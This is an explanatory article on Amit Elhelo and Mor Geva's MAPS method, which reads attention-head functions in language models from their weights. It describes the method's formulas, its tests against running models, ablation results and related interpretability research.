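# Amit Elhelo: research at Tel Aviv University on attention heads in language models

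## Who Amit Elhelo is and what the public record shows

Amit Elhelo is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. With Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, Elhelo developed MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), a method for inferring what attention heads, a type of component in language models, do by examining the model's parameters (its stored numbers) without running the model. They first described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, published the paper in 2025, and it is the only one under Elhelo's name in the society's online archive, the ACL Anthology. Nearly everything on public record about Elhelo's professional life comes from that paper or from the places where it was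 later presented.

### Language models and their attention heads

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is a whole word or, if the word is long or rare, part of one. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, with about 50,000 in OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 130,000 in Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a good model ranks "Paris" at or near the top.

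Those scores depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights stay the same whatever text a user types in, but the intermediate results that the model computes to make its prediction change with the text.

Elhelo and Geva study transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every component takes it as input and adds its output to it, so by the last layer the vector is a sum of many contributions. The model then converts the vector at the final position into scores for the next token.

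Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. In the example above, the vector at "is" starts out with no information about France. A head at that position can find the earlier position that holds "France", take information from it, transform that information using the head's own weights, and add the result to the vector at "is". If the addition raises the score of "Paris", the head has in effect supplied a geographical fact. This is a simplified picture, since many components usually contribute in a real model. Other heads copy a name from earlier in the text or lower the score of some token.

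Heads take on these jobs during training, without anyone assigning them. Pythia 6.9B, a mid-sized open model, has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 5,120. Interpretability researchers try to establish what computations a trained network performs, and heads are well suited to this because they can be examined, or switched off, one at a time. Someone who knows which heads supply a certain kind of fact can begin to explain why a model gave a particular answer, and has some idea where to intervene to change it. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They found a circuit, a set of components that together carry out one task, in which certain heads copied the right name into the answer.

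Researchers have mostly made such discoveries by running a model on chosen texts and watching what the heads do. Elhelo and Geva see three drawbacks in this. First, a head can behave differently on different texts, so a study of one task may miss whatever else the head does. Second, covering everything would mean running the model on an enormous range of inputs, perhaps its whole training corpus, which is expensive, and impossible for outsiders when the developer has not released the data. Third, the texts on which a component responds most strongly can mislead researchers. The main attraction of reading a head's function directly from its weights is that it requires no choice of texts.

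### Publications and appearances

Elhelo and Geva posted the preprint on 16 December 2024 and a revised version on 1 June 2025. In between, Elhelo spoke at the natural language processing laboratory of the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. The laboratory's news list has the talk under 12 January 2025, with Elhelo's name and "TAU", for Tel Aviv University, but no title. Judging by the date, less than four weeks after the preprint, the talk was very likely about MAPS.

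Elhelo and Geva formally published their paper in July 2025, in the proceedings of the ACL's 63rd annual meeting in Vienna. It appears on pages 17701 to 17733 of the volume of long papers, the category for full-length research. They also released their code and the mappings they had computed in a public GitHub repository, under an account in Elhelo's name.

The paper also appeared at ISCOL, the Israeli computational linguistics meeting, on 18 December 2025. ISCOL's *Posters* (2025) lists it in the second of three poster sessions and names both authors, but does not indicate who presented. Geva co-authored six other posters at the meeting, so the listing is not good evidence that Elhelo attended.

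### Gaps in the career record

Elhelo and Geva both give their affiliation as the Blavatnik School of Computer Science at Tel Aviv University. Neither the paper nor the Technion's list gives a degree, rank or job title for Elhelo.

Elhelo may well have been a graduate student supervised by Geva, but searches by name turn up no thesis, seminar notice or university profile that would confirm this. A paper with two authors, the first with no earlier publications in the Anthology and the second a faculty member, often comes out of a master's or doctoral project. But research assistants, undergraduates and visitors publish with faculty members too. There is also no public record of when Elhelo joined Geva's group or of Elhelo's current position.

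In August 2026, Elhelo's author page in the Anthology still listed only one paper, Elhelo and Geva (2025). None of Geva's other Anthology papers from 2025 and 2026 names Elhelo. But the Anthology concentrates on computational linguistics and doesn't cover some of the big machine learning conferences, where interpretability researchers often publish, so one paper is a minimum count. Since the 2025 paper, Elhelo may have published elsewhere, moved into industry or left research, and no public evidence favours one of these possibilities over the others.

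### Mor Geva and the group at Tel Aviv University

Geva's career is much better documented. According to Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Mor Pipek*, a staff page that lists Geva under another surname, she earned a first degree there in computer science and life science in 2016 and a doctorate in computer science in 2022, and became a senior lecturer (roughly an assistant professor) in 2023. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Mor Geva* also lists postdoctoral posts at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, and a current role as a visiting researcher at Google. According to the same page, her research aims to understand the inner workings of large language models in order to make them more transparent and efficient, control their operation and improve their reasoning.

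MAPS grew out of an idea that runs through much of this research. The last step in a language model turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A researcher can apply the same step to other vectors in the model, including vectors of weights, and see which tokens score highest. If they are "Monday", "Friday" and "Tuesday", the vector probably relates to days of the week. In 2021 and 2022 Geva and colleagues used this approach on the MLP layers, the other main type of component in a transformer besides attention heads. In 2023 Guy Dar, Geva and two colleagues also applied it to the weights of attention heads, building on a mathematical description of heads that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had published in 2021. Elhelo and Geva drew on the Dar and Elhage papers to treat a head as a table of scores between pairs of tokens. Earlier researchers had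 mostly used this method to check particular heads they had already found by other means. Elhelo and Geva turned it into a general procedure for surveying every head in a model.

The group's more recent projects include LMEnt (2026), which appears in *Mor Geva*, the Anthology's list of her papers. Daniela Gottesman and colleagues marked every mention of a person, place or other entity in a Wikipedia-based training corpus and trained 12 models on it, so that researchers can trace a model's knowledge back to its training text. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) developed PISCES, which erases a chosen concept from a model by editing the parts of its weights that encode the concept. In their experiments, accuracy on questions about the erased concept fell to as low as 7.7%.

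The project closest to Elhelo's is ROTATE, a method that Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva published in April 2026 in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Like MAPS, it needs only the model's weights, but it works on neurons, the small units that make up the MLP layers. A single neuron often mixes several unrelated concepts, so reading its weights as tokens can produce a jumble. ROTATE searches for directions near the neuron's weight vector that act strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest, on the theory that each such direction stands for one concept. To test this, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one direction at a time from a neuron's output weights and had the model describe what remained. That direction's tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent, but they became somewhat more frequent when a different direction was removed from the same neuron. This is decent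 evidence that the directions are separate from one another, at least in the two layers tested in each of two models.

Avrahamy and colleagues cite the MAPS paper for finding heads with specific functions and for interpreting weights through the vocabulary, so the group has kept building on Elhelo's work. Elhelo is not a co-author of their paper or among the people they thank. This doesn't show whether Elhelo was still in the group by then, since many members of a group have no part in any given paper.

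In their acknowledgements, Elhelo and Geva thank six colleagues for feedback and help with analysis: Samuel Amouyal, Ohav Barbi, Guy Dar, Daniela Gottesman, Yoav Gur-Arieh and Ori Yoran. At least five of the six have written papers with Geva, which suggests Elhelo was working among her regular collaborators. The only funding listed in the MAPS paper is grant 1083/24 from the Israel Science Foundation, a public funder of basic research. ROTATE lists the same grant among several sources of support, so it probably belongs to the group rather than to Elhelo personally.

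### Public views on AI risk

Searches by name turn up no public statement by Elhelo on AI risk, AI safety or AI governance. Readers can't infer Elhelo's views on these subjects from the paper either. People work on interpretability for many reasons, including scientific curiosity, a wish to correct a model's factual errors and worry about what more capable systems might do, and the same experiment can serve all of these. In their introduction, Elhelo and Geva justify MAPS by saying that existing methods overlook some of what heads do and that checking everything by running the model takes too much computation.

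Geva has co-authored work that does address safety. Google Research's *Mor Geva* includes the abstract of a paper on Patchscopes, a framework she helped develop for getting a language model to explain its own internal vectors in ordinary language. The reasons she and her co-authors give for inspecting those vectors include checking that a model's behaviour is in line with human values and being able to "control it before it goes awry". The computer science bibliography dblp also lists Geva as one of 19 co-authors on *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), which deals with removing knowledge from models after training. Elhelo is not an author of either paper, and a co-author's opinions are poor evidence of Elhelo's own.

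## How MAPS reads an attention head's function from its weights

MAPS represents each attention head as a table with one row and one column for every token in the model's vocabulary. The entry in the "France" row and the "Paris" column estimates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it reads from a position that holds "France".

### Why read the weights

Elhelo and Geva object that running a model on chosen texts can miss some of a head's functions, takes too much computation to do exhaustively and can mislead. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) provide support for the first objection in *Successor Heads*. They studied heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2", and found that the same heads also did other jobs. Testing them only on dates and numbers would have missed those jobs. Chosen texts could also mislead if, for example, a head responded most strongly to sentences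 about French cities. It might encode geography, or it might respond to capitalised words that happened to be common in those sentences, and the examples alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

The MAPS table has a row for every token, including ones that no researcher thought to try, but someone still has to decide which rows and columns to look at. The table shows what a head would do with a token based on its weights, which may differ from what the head does in a particular sentence.

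### Where the idea came from

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied toy transformers with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. In models this simple, they could multiply the weights together to get tables of token pairs that described each head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they searched for the largest entries. Most heads in their one-layer model copied, meaning that a token in the text raised its own score. One of several ways they considered to measure copying automatically was to check how often a token is among the k tokens whose scores it raises most. The MAPS score for copying is almost the same measure.

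This approach might have failed in full-sized models, where MLP layers also change the vectors, but Geva's 2021 and 2022 work on those layers suggested that it might work. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended it to all the weights of GPT-2 medium, including those of its attention heads. They also tested whether the vocabulary could serve as a common language between models. In one experiment, they used it to move the weights of a movie-review classifier into a different model that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the resulting model reached 70% accuracy without further training. This result is modest, since guessing gives about 50%, but it would be hard to explain if the token readings were meaningless.

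Gould and colleagues then scanned every head in a range of models for one operation, moving to the next item in a sequence. A head passed the test for "Monday" if its weights scored "Tuesday" above every other day of the week. They called it a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens in their dataset, which included numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

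Elhelo and Geva generalised this from one operation to any operation that can be written as pairs of tokens, and applied it to 20 relations across every head in six models. They also added a way to start from a head and find out what it mainly does, without naming an operation in advance.

### From a head to a table

Two matrices determine what an attention head does. W_QK (for "query" and "key") determines which earlier positions the head reads from. It produces a score for each pair of positions, and the model converts these scores into attention weights that add up to one. W_VO (for "value" and "output") determines what the head writes. The head uses the attention weights to average the vectors at the positions it reads from, then multiplies the average by W_VO. The model adds the product to the residual stream.

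MAPS uses only W_VO. The formula for the table is

M = E · W_VO · U

where E is the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, and U is the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. To get a single entry, take the source token's vector from E, multiply it by W_VO to see what the head would write, and then multiply by the target token's column in U to see how much that would add to the target's score.

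In an invented example with two-number vectors, France is (1, 0) and Egypt is (0, 1). W_VO has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), and the unembedding columns are (0, 1) for Paris and (1, 0) for Cairo. Multiplying France by W_VO gives the first row, (0, 2). Multiplying that by the unembedding columns gives 2 for Paris and 0 for Cairo. Multiplying Egypt by W_VO gives the second row, (1, 0), which results in 0 for Paris and 1 for Cairo.

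| Source token | Paris | Cairo |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 |
| Egypt | 0 | 1 |

This head maps each country to its capital. Real vectors have thousands of numbers. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, so the full table for one head would have about 17 billion entries. But a researcher checking whether a head maps countries to capitals needs only the rows for countries.

Elhelo and Geva adjusted the formula by passing the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying by W_VO, as Gould and colleagues had done. They probably did this because the first MLP layer changes the vectors before most heads receive them. They skipped this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that MLP, and for all heads in Llama 3.1 70B, because they got better results without it. They don't explain why that model should differ.

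### Scoring a head on a relation

A relation is a list of token pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). Its relation score is the share of pairs for which the target is among the k highest-scoring tokens in the source's row:

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs (s, t) with t in the top k of row s) / (number of pairs in R)

In the invented example with k = 1, Paris ranks first for France and Cairo ranks first for Egypt, so the score is 2/2, or 1.

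For GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and the two Pythia models, Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for most relations and to 1 for copying, where they wanted a stricter test. For the Llama 3.1 models they used 25 and 3, because Llama's vocabulary has more ways to write the same thing. Llama has at least 13 tokens for "water", including capitalised forms and the German, French and Spanish words, while Pythia has about five. Relative to vocabulary size, the test for most relations is about equally strict across the models, since 10 out of 50,000 tokens and 25 out of 130,000 are both about 0.02%.

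The pairs came from Wikidata, earlier research datasets, word lists and ChatGPT, and Elhelo and Geva checked the generated ones by hand. They kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens, so the list differs for each vocabulary. They then dropped any relation left with 30 pairs or fewer. Apart from the translation pairs and a relation that maps each year to the next, all the words are English.

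Elhelo and Geva classify a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15% on that relation. This threshold is low enough that a "country to capital" head in Pythia may get 27 of the 32 country–capital pairs wrong, since five hits are enough (5/32 is 15.6%). The lists for GPT-2 xl and Phi-2 have 43 pairs and the list for Llama 3.1 has 45, so a head in any of these models needs seven hits.

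Five hits would be very unlikely by chance, because a random ranking of Pythia's vocabulary would put a given capital in the top ten only about once in 5,000 tries. Gould and colleagues required more than half of the tokens to pass, but they compared the right answer only with other items in the same sequence, so a random ranking would get a day of the week right one time in seven. A more reasonable concern is that "France" and "Paris" already have similar vectors and even a random matrix might link them, so Elhelo and Geva checked the threshold against random matrices. Even so, "implements" is a strong word for a score of 15%, and the score is more informative than the label.

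The score also depends only on rankings within a row. If every number in W_VO were ten times smaller, the score would be the same, even though the head would have far less influence on the model's output. A high relation score is therefore evidence of the direction of a head's effect, but little evidence of its size.

Some heads instead lower the target token's score. To detect this suppression, Elhelo and Geva flip the sign of every entry in a row and take the top k, which selects the k tokens with the lowest original scores. In the invented example, changing the 2 and the 1 in W_VO to −2 and −1 would produce a head that suppresses capitals, scoring 0 on the ordinary relation and 1 on the suppressive version.

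### Finding what a head mainly does

Relation scores can detect only the operations that someone has thought to list. One alternative is to look at the largest entries in the whole table, as Dar and colleagues did. Elhelo and Geva see two problems with this. Some tokens have longer embedding vectors than others, and longer vectors produce larger entries regardless of what the head does. The largest entries may also cluster in a few rows, in which case they show only what the head does to a few tokens.

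Instead, they first find the tokens that the head acts on most, using a saliency score:

σ_t = ‖e_t · W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

Here e_t is the embedding of token t and the double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the score is the factor by which the head's weights stretch the token's embedding. In the invented example, W_VO turns France's embedding, which has length 1, into (0, 2), which has length 2, so France's saliency is 2. Egypt's is 1. If Egypt's embedding were (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), the entry for Egypt and Cairo would rise to 10 and become the largest in the table, but Egypt's saliency would still be 1 because the score divides by the embedding's original length.

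For each head, Elhelo and Geva take the 30 tokens with the highest saliency and list the five highest-scoring targets for each. They give the list to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and ask it to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 xl, the mappings selected by saliency overlapped with those selected by size by only about 1% on average.

### What the method leaves out

The biggest omission in MAPS is W_QK. M shows what a head would write if it read from "France", but not whether it ever does, or in which sentences. A head could have a perfect score for capitals and almost never apply that mapping.

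MAPS also ignores the head's bias terms, which are fixed numbers that the model adds after multiplying by the weights. This is probably a smaller problem because attention weights add up to one, which means the biases contribute the same vector to the head's output whichever tokens it attends to. They can shift the rankings in every row, but they can't by themselves link France to Paris and Egypt to Cairo. Llama 3.1's attention heads don't have bias terms.

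More fundamentally, the method covers only operations that can be expressed as pairs of tokens. Elhelo and Geva note that it is likely to miss features such as idioms and position. A head that copies the previous word would look like any other copying head, because M does not encode position.

The method also fits early layers poorly. Multiplying by U treats a head's output as if it went straight to the final prediction, but early heads may compute general-purpose features for later layers to use. For late heads, the problem is the input. The vector at "France" may by then contain a lot of information from the rest of the sentence, while the table starts from the word alone. Elhelo and Geva suggest that learned linear mappings between layers might improve results in early layers, but they didn't test this.

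### Attempts to read W_QK

No one appears to have published an equivalent of MAPS for W_QK, which would use only the weights to survey where every head in a large model directs its attention. Elhage and colleagues and Dar and colleagues did write W_QK as a table of token pairs, but such a table is harder to use. Attention depends on the current token, the earlier token and usually the distance between them, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that scores for different current tokens aren't on a common scale.

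Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, got furthest with weights alone, by studying only the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. They examined how the model reassembles words that its vocabulary splits up. Each vector in that layer is a token embedding plus a position embedding, rescaled, so they could split the attention score exactly into parts that depend on tokens, on positions or on both. When the current token is "iens", the two tokens that one head favours most, out of 50,257, are "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". The position parts favoured nearby tokens, which also helps to reassemble words. On real text, that head's attention followed the predicted pattern closely. In another head, position was a poor guide because the token part dominated. The exact split works only in the first layer, and it relies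 on GPT-2's learned position embeddings, which Llama lacks.

Without such care, the results can be patchy. In an informal experiment, *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick multiplied word embeddings by the query-key weights of BERT, an older language model, and listed the closest tokens. For "drive", one head gave "disk", "disc" and "flash", as though it attended to words that show which kind of drive is meant. For "sofa", the same head gave mostly fragments such as "ha", "da" and "um".

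Other researchers have given up on reading W_QK through the vocabulary and look for important directions in the matrix instead. Singular value decomposition splits W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the current position and one for the earlier position. Attention is high when the vectors at the two positions line up with the same pair. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked whether these directions match the features a head responds to. The match was close in a toy model where they knew the features, and they proved that it must occur under certain conditions. In Pythia 160M, one to four pairs were typically enough to account for a head's attention to a token. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true features of a real model, and it covers only heads that earlier researchers had linked to one task. The method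 also requires running the model to see which directions are active.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes a similar mix of methods, finding candidate pairs of query and key components in the weights and then testing them on prompts. The clearest result from 2,160 such tests came from one head on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", where removing the query component sharply shifted the head's attention to the first token. This single selected success gives little indication of how often candidates found in the weights are correct.

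Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise a different difficulty that also affects MAPS. They trained a procedure to break a small four-layer model's weights into simple parts, and measured how strongly each query part interacts with each key part at different distances. A single query-key pair accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens, and it was spread over most of the heads in its layer. When they removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell in every head that had shown it strongly. MAPS scores each head separately, so if the writing of information is also spread across heads, an operation could fall below the 15% threshold in every head, and MAPS would miss it.

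## Tests of MAPS against running models

MAPS computes a table from a head's weights to predict what the head will do, but the prediction may be wrong. Elhelo and Geva compared relation scores with what heads output while a model runs. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads to see whether the model could still do the task.

### Relations, models and a random control

The 20 relations fall into four categories. The algorithmic ones are copying a word, copying a name, giving a word's first or last letter, and going from one year to the next. The knowledge relations link countries to capitals and languages, things to broader categories (tiger to animal), products to companies, and jobs to workplaces (chef to kitchen). The eight linguistic relations include antonyms, past tenses and comparatives. The two translation relations are English to French and English to Spanish.

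The six models are GPT-2 xl (the largest GPT-2), Microsoft's Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Elhelo and Geva mapped the heads of all six but reported correlation and ablation results for every model except Phi-2.

Before running any model, Elhelo and Geva checked whether random matrices could pass the 15% threshold. For each layer, they drew as many random matrices as the layer has heads, matching the average mean and standard deviation of the real W_VO matrices. In five models, no random matrix passed on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

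So an arbitrary matrix almost never reaches 15%. This control is less useful for ruling out that a head scores well only because "France" and "Paris" have similar vectors. A random matrix scrambles that similarity, but a trained head that passed its input through nearly unchanged would preserve it, and might score on country to capital without storing any geography. The identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, would have been a better control for this, but Elhelo and Geva don't report one.

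### Comparing scores with outputs

For the correlation test, Elhelo and Geva put each source word into a short text, such as "This is a document about England", and recorded each head's output at that word's position. They multiplied the output by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the target, here "London", was among the top k tokens. The share of source-target pairs that passed is the head's observed score, to compare with the relation score from its weights. They used a short text rather than the source word alone because heads tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is.

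The other three templates were "No England means no", "The story of England contains" and "When I think about England I think about". None of them includes a request for a capital or a translation, so the test measures what heads do when a word merely appears in the prompt.

They ran the test in two settings. In the first, they forced each head to attend only to the source word's position. The head then applied W_VO to the vector that reached it, so this setting mostly tested whether the embedding used by MAPS approximates that vector well. In the second, the head could attend to the whole text as usual, and might attend mostly to other positions.

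A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly across the model's heads, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Relation | Source word only | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
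| Pythia 6.9B | Country to capital | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Copying | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 xl | Copying | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Most correlations in the restricted setting are above 0.7, which is good evidence that the embedding is an adequate stand-in. Elhelo and Geva note that some of the weak correlations involve relations that no head really implements. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the best head for work to location scores only 10%. This can't fully explain the weak correlations, because the best head for homophones (such as steal and steel) scores only 8%, yet the correlation for that relation is 0.85.

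Averaged over relations, normal attention lowered the correlation from the restricted setting by about 0.06 in the two Llama models, but by 0.15 to 0.18 in the Pythia models and GPT-2 xl. The results for suppression were similar, with some worse failures. The correlation for suppressing names in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.99 in the restricted setting and 0.95 with normal attention, while for suppressing last letters in Pythia 6.9B it was 0.30 and 0.08.

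A high correlation doesn't mean that a head with a relation score of 80% produces the target 80% of the time, because the correlation would still be 1 if every head's observed score were a third of its relation score. A few heads can also largely determine the result, since only five of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads pass the threshold for country to capital. Both scores also depend on the same unembedding matrix, so if that matrix misrepresents what an early head contributes to later layers, the two scores will be wrong in the same way and still agree.

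### How the prompt changes a head's behaviour

A head's observed score can depend on the prompt. To compare MAPS with earlier studies, Elhelo and Geva examined head 8.11 in GPT-2 small (layer 8, head 11, counting from zero), which has a relation score of 0.88 for name copying. Its observed score was 0.23 when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name. The score rose to 0.92 when the prompt listed "John" and "Donna", each followed by an arrow and the same name again, and then gave a new name and an arrow.

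The head's weights were the same both times, so the results probably differed because the second prompt led the head to attend to the name. W_QK controls where a head attends, and MAPS leaves it out. Other name-copying heads that the earlier study hadn't listed fit this explanation. When these heads could attend only to the name, their relation scores and observed scores correlated at 0.94.

A head's role can change even within a single text. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) tracks which heads in Llama 3.1 8B fetch information from earlier in the text as the model writes its answer. At some step, 238 heads did so, although researchers usually pick a fixed set of about 20. This supports the case for reading weights, since testing on a few prompts would miss many of these heads.

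### Names of more than one token

MAPS computes its scores from single-token words, but many names are longer. "Saudi Arabia" takes at least two tokens, so no single row of the table corresponds to it. The model must combine the parts into something a head can use by the time it reaches the end of the name.

For 11 relations, Elhelo and Geva collected new pairs with a multi-token source and a single-token target. They repeated the correlation test on GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, using the original relation scores. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than the one for single-token words or within 0.05 of it. In the other 11 comparisons, it was up to 0.13 lower but never below 0.63.

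This suggests that a country-to-capital head found with one-token countries also works on longer names. But some single-token correlations were weak, so a result within 0.05 of them is weak too. With normal attention, the correlation for name copying in Pythia 12B was 0.38 for single-token names and 0.33 for longer ones.

### Switching heads off

Even if a head writes "Paris" whenever it reads "France", the model might not depend on that head. To test whether models do, Elhelo and Geva chose 13 relations and wrote a prompt for each that requires the model to apply the relation. For capitals, the prompt was "The capital of France is", with the country varied. For pronouns, it was a list of examples, such as "mother" with "she" and "father" with "he", followed by a new noun.

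They ranked the heads by relation score and removed them cumulatively, starting from the top, by setting their outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt. They stopped when accuracy reached zero, when no heads with a score above zero remained, or after 150 heads (250 for Llama 3.1 70B).

For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads, averaging the results over five draws. They also tested the model without its relation heads on up to five control tasks on other relations. A control task had to share few heads with the target relation and have similar accuracy before any heads were removed. If accuracy falls on the target task but not on the control tasks, the removed heads probably matter for that relation in particular.

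| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After random removal | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.92 |
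| Llama 3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |
| Pythia 6.9B, adjective to comparative | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.68, 0.51 |

The results for capitals are the most convincing. Pythia 12B got 31 of 32 capitals right before the heads MAPS identified were removed and none afterward. Its accuracy barely changed on the control tasks, or when random heads were removed instead. The Llama 3.1 8B result may be even better evidence, because removing only 19 heads, less than 2% of the total, lowered accuracy to 0.22.

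Other results are less specific. In Pythia 6.9B, removing random heads halved accuracy on comparatives, so that task seems fragile whichever heads are removed. Four of the ten relations tested in that model had no suitable control task.

The paper reports changes in accuracy relative to the starting accuracy, so the percentages can be large when that accuracy is low. Elhelo and Geva write that accuracy on control tasks in Pythia 12B fell by at most 33%, but that was a fall of one percentage point, from 0.03 to 0.02. In GPT-2 xl, a rise from 0.04 to 0.15 on another control task appears as a gain of 250%.

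The experiment removed 75 heads at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the 15% threshold for the country-to-capital relation, so more than half of the removed heads were below it. The experiment is good evidence that ranking heads by relation score puts important ones near the top, but it doesn't establish that a head scoring 15% contributes much by itself.

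### What removal can miss or exaggerate

The small drops in Llama 3.1 70B are harder to interpret. For pronouns, Elhelo and Geva removed every head with a relation score above zero, and the model still got 98% right.

Accuracy may miss some effects of removing a head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) uses the example of GPT-2 small, which got 99.5% on a simple copying task. When accuracy is that high, removing a head can greatly lower the probability that the model gives to the right answer without changing which answer ranks first. Huang recommends measuring that probability. The ablation results for MAPS include only accuracy, so the pronoun heads could have had an effect that the test didn't detect.

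Models also compensate for missing heads, an effect called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran Pythia 1B on a million tokens and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They measured how much each head had added directly to the correct next token's score and how far that score fell after the replacement. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, though the amount varied greatly from token to token.

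Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from a rescaling step. Before producing its final scores, a model divides the vector by roughly its own length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda found that setting outputs to zero can change the length especially strongly, and doing this to one head of Pythia 160M sometimes raised the score of the correct token. Llama models use a variant of the same rescaling.

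Removing many heads together gets around part of this problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies eight heads in GPT-2 small that act as backups for three primary heads. Removing heads one at a time distinguished the backups from other heads with a score of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much each head's effect grew once the primary heads were gone raised the score to 0.94. MAPS has an advantage here because a backup head's weights are the same whether or not the primary heads are working. If those weights contain the relation, the backup is removed along with the other heads. MLP layers can still compensate, and so can any head whose role doesn't show up in its relation score.

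Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Setting a head's output to zero removes both the part that varies with the text and any constant part that later layers may rely on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, compares zeroing with replacing the output by its average, which keeps the constant part. It treats a large drop in performance after zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the head "under complete removal".

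Random heads are also an imperfect comparison because they are drawn from the whole model, while relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Some of the difference could therefore be due to the layers rather than the relation. Huang used a second control that drew heads from the same layers. When heads were removed one at a time, the log-probability of the right answer fell by an average of 0.412 for the five heads that mattered most for copying, compared with 0.051 for heads from the same layers and 0.029 for heads from anywhere. The choice of control made little difference here, which is mildly reassuring about MAPS. But the same five heads did not reliably matter more for copying than for arithmetic, so the control tasks are an important part of the evidence.

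### Where the two tests disagree

Copying in Pythia 6.9B looks weak in the correlation test, with a correlation of 0.45 under normal attention. But removing 150 heads ranked by their copying scores cut the model's accuracy on a copying task from 1.00 to 0.07, while removing random heads left it at 0.99. The prompts probably explain the difference. "This is a document about" does little to make a head copy the next word, whereas the ablation prompt consists of words followed by their own copies. As with head 8.11, the ability was in the weights, but the first prompt didn't elicit it.

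Pronouns in Llama 3.1 8B show the opposite pattern. The correlation is 0.89 in the restricted setting and 0.79 with normal attention, so relation scores are a good guide to which heads write pronouns. But removing all 35 heads with a positive score left accuracy at 0.98. A high correlation can show that heads write what their weights suggest, but the model may have other ways to reach the same answer.

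Elhelo and Geva also ran the two tests at different positions, measuring correlation at the source word but removing heads only at the end of the prompt. In "The capital of France is", a head that adds information about Paris at the word "France" would keep working during the ablation, and a later head could carry that information to the end. Some of the heads that seemed dispensable in Llama may have acted earlier in the prompt.

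## What MAPS found across models and how people judged its descriptions

Elhelo and Geva scored every head in six models on each relation that had enough word pairs in the model's vocabulary. For GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they also asked GPT-4o to describe what each head mainly does, and five graduate students checked a sample of the descriptions.

### Where the relation heads are

In every model, most of the heads that pass the 15% threshold are in the middle and upper layers. Fewer heads may pass in the early layers partly because the method works poorly there. A head whose work doesn't translate into tokens would score zero, just like a head that does nothing of interest.

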